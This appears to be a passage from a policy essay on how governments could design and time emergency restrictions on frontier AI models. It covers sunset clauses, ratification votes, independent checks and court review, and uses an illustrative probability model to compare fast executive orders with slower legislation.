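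Automatic lapse stops officials from leaving an order in place while they look for reasons to justify it, but it also gives anyone who wants the order to fail a reason to delay. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar problem in a proposed framework that would let developers release a model if CAISI didn't finish testing in time. The check would depend on CAISI's capacity, which a president who disliked AI regulation could reduce by cutting staff. A developer could also withhold access until time ran out. The law could prevent this by pausing the deadline until CAISI gets access, but only Congress could protect the agency's budget.

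Under Rasser's timetable, officials could also withdraw an order as short as June's well before the written determination was due, and they might never explain it. Congress could prevent this by requiring the determination even when an order ends early.

### Reasons, independent checks and courts

Written reasons are meant to fix a problem with the June order, which didn't explain the danger or how Anthropic could get the order lifted. Under the FRONTIER Act, every emergency order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. Italy's block on ChatGPT suggests such conditions work. But the secretary would only have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind, so a provisional order could last 45 days while only the developer and congressional committees saw the reasons.

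The voluntary reviews under President Trump's June executive order have a similar gap. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that when the government reviewed GPT-5.6, nobody had defined when the 30 days began, what would justify an extension or what happened when time ran out. It proposes releasing a model by default at the deadline unless the government cites a legal power and states its reasons.

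Independent checking is meant to catch officials who are wrong or who rely on a company with something to gain. Many critics expect industry to capture any such checker. The FAA illustrates the risk. It let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and a House committee later called its oversight "grossly insufficient". Rasser's proposed protections include staggered fixed terms for the agency's leaders, limits on moving between the agency and industry, several competing evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of company fees. The FRONTIER Act offers weaker protection because the largest developers would hire their own government-licensed auditors, who might hope to be hired again. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five leading developers, government testers could be faster and more independent.

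Government testers are more exposed to politics, however. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, and left it without a quorum. Rasser concedes that CAISI is politically exposed today, but claims that a statutory agency would carry strictly less risk of capture than the present system. That claim is too confident, because a captured agency could make a bad decision look more credible than a phone call between a chief executive and a cabinet secretary would. Publishing the test results would help outsiders notice such a decision, at least when the results aren't classified.

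Court review is the strongest remedy for an unlawful order but often the slowest. The FRONTIER Act would bar courts from reviewing a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except for claims that the law is unconstitutional. Before then, the developer could ask for a hearing at which the secretary would have to disclose the evidence and justify the order, but the secretary would also decide the outcome. An 18-day order like the one in June would again end before any judge reviewed it.

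Aviation law has a faster procedure. When the FAA revokes a pilot's or airline's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask another agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency. The Board has five days to decide. It usually sides with the FAA, but the FAA has to prepare a case that someone else will examine within a week. An AI law could give a court the same narrow question and deadline, and keep the emergency order in force until the court ruled.

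### The record of sunset clauses

A sunset clause, which ends a measure on a set date unless someone renews it, is meant to prevent entrenchment. The best-known examples are in the PATRIOT Act, 16 of whose surveillance powers Congress set in 2001 to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. The other two covered access to business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. Congress moved their expiry date nine times in all before they lapsed on 15 March 2020, more than 14 years after the original date.

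One of those deadlines did lead to reform. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using the business records power to collect data on Americans' phone calls in bulk. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no counterterrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference, and an appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law didn't allow it. The powers were due to expire weeks later, so the programme's defenders could not keep it by blocking reform. The Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the FISA Provisions* describes how Congress renewed the powers with new limits after a one-day lapse. The deadline forced Congress to decide, and it made a better decision because of the information that the leak, the board's review and the court ruling had provided.

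The powers finally expired more because lawmakers disagreed than because they decided the powers were no longer needed. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the House passed a three-year renewal without any committee or floor amendments. The Senate instead passed a 77-day extension without debate, and EFF says the House left town without voting on it. Even after the powers expired, they still applied to investigations that had begun before the deadline.

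The expiry date in Britain's Coronavirus Act worked much better as a safeguard than the Act's six-monthly votes. The Act went through Parliament in six days in March 2020. Its temporary powers were to expire after two years, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep them. Members kept them by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a counted vote in October 2021. Prosecutors had found that every charge they reviewed under the power to detain potentially infectious people was wrong, but members could reject that power only by rejecting all the temporary powers. Ministers ended some powers early, and most of the rest expired on schedule in March 2022.

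Systematic evidence on sunset clauses is limited, and *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2018) noted how few empirical studies existed. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* reviews the American enthusiasm for these clauses in the 1970s and concludes that legislators rubber-stamped most of the expiring laws. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, a study of Israel's parliament, found many good uses of temporary laws, but also found that governments used them to overcome objections and avoid scrutiny by legislators, courts and the press. Government bills with sunset clauses passed significantly more often than government bills overall. Some of these bills may have been urgent and would have passed anyway, but if the clauses made the difference, a sunset clause can help a government obtain a power that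 legislators would otherwise refuse.

*Sunset Legislation in Israel during the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that Israel relied on temporary laws much more during the pandemic, and compares them with emergency regulations, the main alternative. A temporary law at least has to pass parliament.

Legislators are less likely to renew a power out of habit if they vote on each power separately and receive an independent report on its use beforehand. Ackerman's escalator would also raise the majority needed for each successive renewal. The FRONTIER Act includes none of these safeguards for its emergency orders. A final order would expire after 90 days, but this is a weak protection against entrenchment because the secretary could renew the order any number of times by making a new finding, and Congress would only be notified.

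### Ratification after the fact

A vote soon after an emergency measure can supply some of the consent it lacked at the start. Ministers made most of England's lockdown rules under a 1984 public health law, not the Coronavirus Act. The 1984 law let them make urgent rules immediately, but these lapsed unless both houses approved them within 28 days, not counting longer breaks in Parliament's sittings. The first lockdown began on 26 March 2020, and the Commons didn't approve the rules until 4 May. In June, members debated some amendments that ministers had already replaced, so a vote on them could give people very little say.

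Canada's Emergencies Act works faster. On 14 February 2022 the government invoked it against truck drivers and other protesters who had occupied central Ottawa, and used it to freeze some of their bank accounts. The House of Commons confirmed the emergency by 185 votes to 151 a week later, and the government ended it two days after that, while the Senate was still debating. The Act also required a public inquiry, at which Prime Minister Justin Trudeau testified. In February 2023 the inquiry found, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold, but a federal judge ruled in January 2024 that it hadn't.

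The vote was quick but split largely along party lines, so it probably changed few minds. The public learned much more from the inquiry, because it obtained internal documents and questioned ministers. An AI law could use both, with a vote within days on whether the order continues and a later inquiry into whether it was justified.

### Tying an order to a dated decision

An emergency order is easier to accept if it starts a public process with deadlines that are already fixed. In Canada, the government had to set up an inquiry within 60 days of the emergency's end, and the inquiry's report had to reach Parliament within 360 days of the emergency's end. So ministers who had used the emergency powers couldn't decide afterwards that an inquiry was unnecessary.

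In the virus example, the agency's determination on day 33 could start a wider debate about whether any model with such an ability should be open to the public. A mini-public organised at Taiwan's pace would take five to nine weeks, finishing between days 68 and 96. Congress could hold hearings during the same weeks and vote by day 120. The restriction would end that day unless both chambers had voted to continue it.

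A promise of later deliberation means little if the people who make it can cancel it. The National Emergencies Act lets members of Congress force a vote on ending an emergency within a set number of days. In March 2025, when some members wanted to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico, House leaders passed a rule that the remaining days of the session didn't count toward that deadline. The rule kept the House from voting on the emergency for the rest of the year. An automatic expiry date is more credible because the restriction ends if leaders avoid the vote.

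The law also needs to prevent officials from extending an expired measure by reissuing it. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a second provisional order unless the facts had materially changed, and an AI law could apply the same rule to any measure that lapsed on day 120. Congress could also fund the mini-public in advance and have it run by an office outside the department that issued the order. People react badly when a government ignores a mini-public's advice, so the law should set out what must happen to the recommendations, such as a vote in Congress.

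The one serious danger of automatic expiry is that Congress may fail to agree, as it did in March 2020. If a company runs the model on its own servers, the government can restrict it again when new evidence appears. But if the order had stopped a developer from publishing a model for download, a single missed vote could allow a release that can't be reversed. For those models, the restriction could loosen by default instead of ending. On day 120, the developer could offer the model to everyone through its own servers, while the ban on downloads continued for one more fixed period, long enough for Congress to try another vote.

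## When is a fast measure worth the risk of backlash?

If powerful AI is likely to arrive within about a year, a fast measure is worth almost any risk of backlash, because a slower law would probably come too late. If the median forecast puts its arrival five years away, a fast measure does more harm than good if it has more than about a 30% chance of wrecking the law that should follow it. These figures come from a simple model made to illustrate the tradeoff, not from published research. Several of its inputs are guesses, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

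### A race between arrival and reversal

In the model, powerful AI arrives at a constant yearly rate, L. The chance that it hasn't arrived after *t* years is exp(−L*t*). That chance falls to one half at the median forecast, so L = ln 2 ÷ median. With a two-year median, L is about 0.35 a year.

A measure takes *d* years to start, and after that someone ends it at a yearly rate *h*. To be in force when powerful AI arrives, it first has to start in time, which has a chance of exp(−L*d*). Then the AI has to arrive before anyone ends the measure. When two events each happen at a constant rate, the chance that one comes first is its share of the combined rate. If buses pass a stop at random three times as often as trams, the next vehicle will be a bus three times out of four. So the chance that the AI comes first is L ÷ (L + *h*), and the two chances multiply:

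chance in force at arrival = exp(−L*d*) × L ÷ (L + *h*)

Suppose an executive order takes three months to start (*d* = 0.25) and has a reversal rate of 0.5 per year, so it lasts two years on average. A law takes two and a half years to start (*d* = 2.5) and has a reversal rate of 0.05 per year, so it lasts 20 years on average. If the median time until the AI arrives is two years, the order has a 92% chance of starting in time and, if it does, a 41% chance of lasting until the AI arrives, or 38% overall. The law has a 42% chance of starting in time and, if it does, an 87% chance of lasting, or 37% overall.

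| Median arrival | Fast order in force | Slow law in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 49% | 16% |
| 2 years | 38% | 37% |
| 3 years | 30% | 46% |
| 5 years | 21% | 52% |

The order and the law are equal at a median of just over two years, close to the early end of Demis Hassabis's forecast. If the median is shorter, the law usually arrives too late, and if it is longer, someone has usually reversed the order.

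The result depends heavily on how long the law takes. If a legislature finished in one year, the pace of California's SB 53, the law would have a 47% chance of being in force at a one-year median, nearly matching the order, and a 62% chance at a two-year median, easily beating it.

### Doing both

A government can also use a fast measure to cover the gap until the law takes effect, but the measure might cause a backlash that stops the law from passing. If the chance of this is *b*, adding the fast measure is worthwhile when the protection it gives during the gap is greater than *b* times the protection the law would have given.

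If the median arrival time is three years, powerful AI has a 24% chance of arriving during the gap, while the fast measure is in force. The law alone has a 46% chance of being in force when powerful AI arrives. The break-even value of *b* is therefore 24 ÷ 46, or 52%.

| Median arrival | Law alone | Both, with no backlash | Break-even chance of backlash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16% | 62% | None: doing both always wins |
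| 2 years | 37% | 69% | 87% |
| 3 years | 46% | 70% | 52% |
| 5 years | 52% | 68% | 31% |

In this version, the fast measure ends after 30 months even if backlash has stopped the law. If the measure instead stayed in force until someone reversed it, the break-even chance at three years would rise to about 60%.

Nobody has measured *b* for AI. After COVID-19, at least 30 of the 50 US states permanently weakened their public health powers, which would suggest a *b* of around 60%. At that level, adding a fast measure would be worthwhile at a two-year median but not at three years. But pandemic rules burdened nearly everyone, so 60% is probably too high for an order that binds a few AI companies. A fast measure might even help the law pass. A month after the Commerce Department shut off Anthropic's models, Jay Obernolte introduced a bill that would give such emergency orders a proper legal basis,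 though the shutdown may not have been the reason.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists several ways a pause in AI development could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would be useful. A campaign for a pause may also lead AI companies and officials to close ranks and push safety researchers aside. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, but the first risk is the most worrying for a fast measure, because an early restriction that works may look as pointless as one that was never needed.

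### Does a fast measure last long enough?

A reversal rate of 0.5 a year is much higher than political scientists find for executive orders in general. Presidents revoke 1 to 4% of those a year, or perhaps 7 to 15% of recent ones. The rate for AI measures is closer to 0.5. Executives or regulators made six well-known measures alone: Italy's blocks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek, President Biden's order, the Diffusion Rule, President Trump's order against state AI laws and the June 2026 shutdown. By December 2026 these had been in force for a combined 4.5 years, if Italy's DeepSeek block was still in place then. A new administration ended two of them because it disagreed with them, a rate of about 0.44 a year. The ChatGPT block and the June shutdown don't count as reversals because they ended after the companies made changes. This estimate is very uncertain, since both reversals followed the same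 election.

Some reversals come from the official who took the measure rather than from opponents. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents revoking their own orders accounted for about 29% of all revocations. An official who acts in a hurry may change course once better information arrives, and that can be a good reason to end a measure.

The next table varies the reversal rate of the fast measure and keeps the slow law as before.

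| Yearly reversal rate | Median at which order and law are equal | Break-even backlash, 2-year median | 3-year median | 5-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | None: the order always wins | None | 80% | 48% |
| 0.15 | 4.1 years | None | 71% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 years | 87% | 52% | 31% |
| 1 | 1.5 years | 61% | 36% | 21% |

The reversal rate matters a great deal to a government choosing between an order and a law. It matters less if the order only fills the gap before the law, because the order then needs to last just 27 months. At a three-year median, even an order that lasts one year on average is worth adding if its chance of wrecking the law is below 36%.

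The first row also casts doubt on the slow law's rate, because 0.04 is lower than the 0.05 used for laws in the model. Most executive orders are routine, so they probably last longer than a controversial order on AI would. But laws can also fail early, as Australia's carbon price did. If the law's reversal rate were 0.15, the order would remain the better choice up to a median of about 2.6 years instead of two.

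### Planning without a date

Forecasters are less sure about when advanced AI will arrive than their median dates suggest. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for the whole range of plausible dates. His own forecast is for AI that doubles the pace of science and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with people's. His median is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. In a later interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he kept that median but could not rule out arrival within nine months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, has a median of 2030 but still gives a 10% chance that AI matching top experts will take more than 25 years.

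This kind of uncertainty strengthens the case for doing both. Suppose a minister thinks the right median is equally likely to be one year or ten, which makes the overall median about 2.6 years. Putting 2.6 years into the model gives a break-even chance of backlash of 62%, while averaging the results for one year and ten years gives 83%. The second figure is higher because the fast measure is most valuable if AI comes soon, and a single middle date gives too little weight to that possibility.

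Ord compares an official who picks a comfortable date from the plausible range to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. He warns that the uncertainty probably won't clear up until powerful AI is almost here, when a government will have time only for "knee-jerk responses". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also says that waiting for expert consensus isn't viable. It recommends investing in what is useful on any timeline, such as technical staff and the ability to test models, but warns that many preparations may not be ready if the shortest credible forecasts are right.

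However, a short timeline doesn't automatically deserve the most effort. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates how likely a scenario is from how much good people can do in it. It tentatively concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover achieve the most if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years, because people then have some time to build up resources. Efforts to improve what happens after AI has arrived safely seem to achieve the most if full automation takes ten years or more. In the model, having a measure in force is equally valuable whenever AI arrives, but a fast order may achieve little if the government is unprepared.

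### The option value of waiting

Waiting can be worthwhile even when acting now looks beneficial, because a decision-maker may learn something that changes the decision. Economists call this benefit option value. *Option value*, an introductory guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will change permanently to $300 or $100 with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now has an expected profit of $600. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit in today's money is about $773. Waiting is worth about $173 more because it lets the firm avoid building a factory that would lose money.

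*The value of waiting in lawmaking* (2004) applies this reasoning to legislation. A legislature can't recover the cost of making a law that turns out to be useless, and it often doesn't know what the benefits will be, so it may do better to wait. The article adds that waiting has less of an advantage when a law would provide information once in force. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006) found that waiting is more valuable the more precise a rule is. A government can therefore act earlier if it uses a broad rule and leaves the details for later. But a broad rule gives officials more discretion, which was one of the main complaints about the June shutdown.

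The published work closest to the model is Fagan and Khan's *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*. In it, a crisis arrives at a random time, and a protective rule reduces the damage only if it is already in force. A government that acts too early, though, may adopt a badly designed or unnecessary rule. Fagan and Khan add that people prepare more when they expect the rule soon, which is a reason to act earlier. AI companies might similarly hire testers before a law takes effect. But Fagan and Khan's model leaves out repeal, and companies that expect the next president to scrap a rule may not prepare for it.

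Whether option value favors waiting or acting now depends on how fast people learn compared with how fast the danger grows. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that in climate policy, waiting can be best if learning is fast and the climate changes slowly. If learning is slow and there is a risk of soon passing a tipping point, early action is better. The factory owner is certain to learn the price next year, but a government has no such assurance about AI. If Ord is right, the decisive evidence may come too late to use.

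Governments can get that evidence sooner. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends measures that produce it, including public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers and reports of harmful incidents. Fast measures like these have option value of their own because they cost companies fairly little and give legislators better information for writing the slow law.

A ban, by contrast, can stop people from learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by using a technology from learning by waiting. They propose a cap on how quickly a company may scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that, in their model, this cap gives the public the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator knows neither how the company learns nor exactly how much it favours risk. They also think a 2023 open letter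 calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems caused no significant harm and people learned a great deal from them. On their view, a pause in 2023 would have been a mistake even without a backlash, because people would have missed much of that learning.

### Early powers and late pauses

Starting early is better in the model, but Bostrom favours pausing late because he expects safety research to progress fastest once developers can directly study a system close to deployment. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

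His reasoning depends partly on a moral choice to count only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He also assumes that superintelligence could raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Under those assumptions, launching it immediately is better than never launching it unless the risk of killing everyone exceeds 97%. Anyone who gives weight to future generations could accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk. But his point about timing doesn't depend on whose interests count, since a pause does more good when researchers can make better use of it.

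A government can follow both pieces of advice by creating a power early and waiting to use it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding heavy regulation in the short term while building the government's capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. An order limited to hiring testers and requiring incident reports gives opponents little to resent, so its *b* should be low. But unlike a halt to training, it prevents little harm unless someone also has the authority to stop a model.

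Even a halt protects people only if researchers use the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that wants to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying AI by more than a year. The regulator can make a developer put all its computing power into safety research first, then develop AI at the pace it would have kept without the rule, so that it reaches every milestone late by the length of the pause. Because the developer has more computing power by then, development takes a smaller share of it and the rest can go to more safety research. If safety research is barely productive enough for this to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. But those figures depend on the judgements of one forecasting group, and nobody knows how productive safety research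 is. If it is much less productive than the group thinks, the regulator can't both limit the risk and keep the delay within a year.

### Bad measures, abuse and consent

The model assumes that the fast measure works as well as the slow law. If it prevents only half as much harm, every break-even figure falls by half, to 43% at a two-year median, 26% at three years and 15% at five. At a one-year median, doing both is still always better. The fast measure could also make things worse even without backlash, for example by driving development to less careful companies abroad.

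The model also gives the best possible score to any measure that is never reversed, even if the reason for it has gone and officials use it to punish a company they dislike. Such abuse does harm every year, whether or not powerful AI arrives. Lawyers recommend temporary measures tied to later deliberation. These would score worse in the model if they lapsed before the law was ready, but they would limit this harm.

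A restriction may also delay powerful AI, an effect that is not included in the model. If a fast measure moved the median arrival time from two years to three, the law's chance of being in force would rise from 37% to 46%. This further strengthens the case for acting quickly, provided the measure slows AI everywhere and not just at one company.

Consent matters too, even when nobody protests. Thomas Christiano holds that a government wrongs people when it imposes rules without giving them an equal say, whatever the results. One could give this wrong a fixed weight and ask how large it would have to be to rule out the fast measure. Before accounting for backlash, the measure adds 46 percentage points of protection at a one-year median but only 16 at five years, so a much smaller weight would rule it out on the longer timeline. Christiano would probably reject the calculation, because it treats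 people's right to an equal say as something a government may trade away for large enough benefits.
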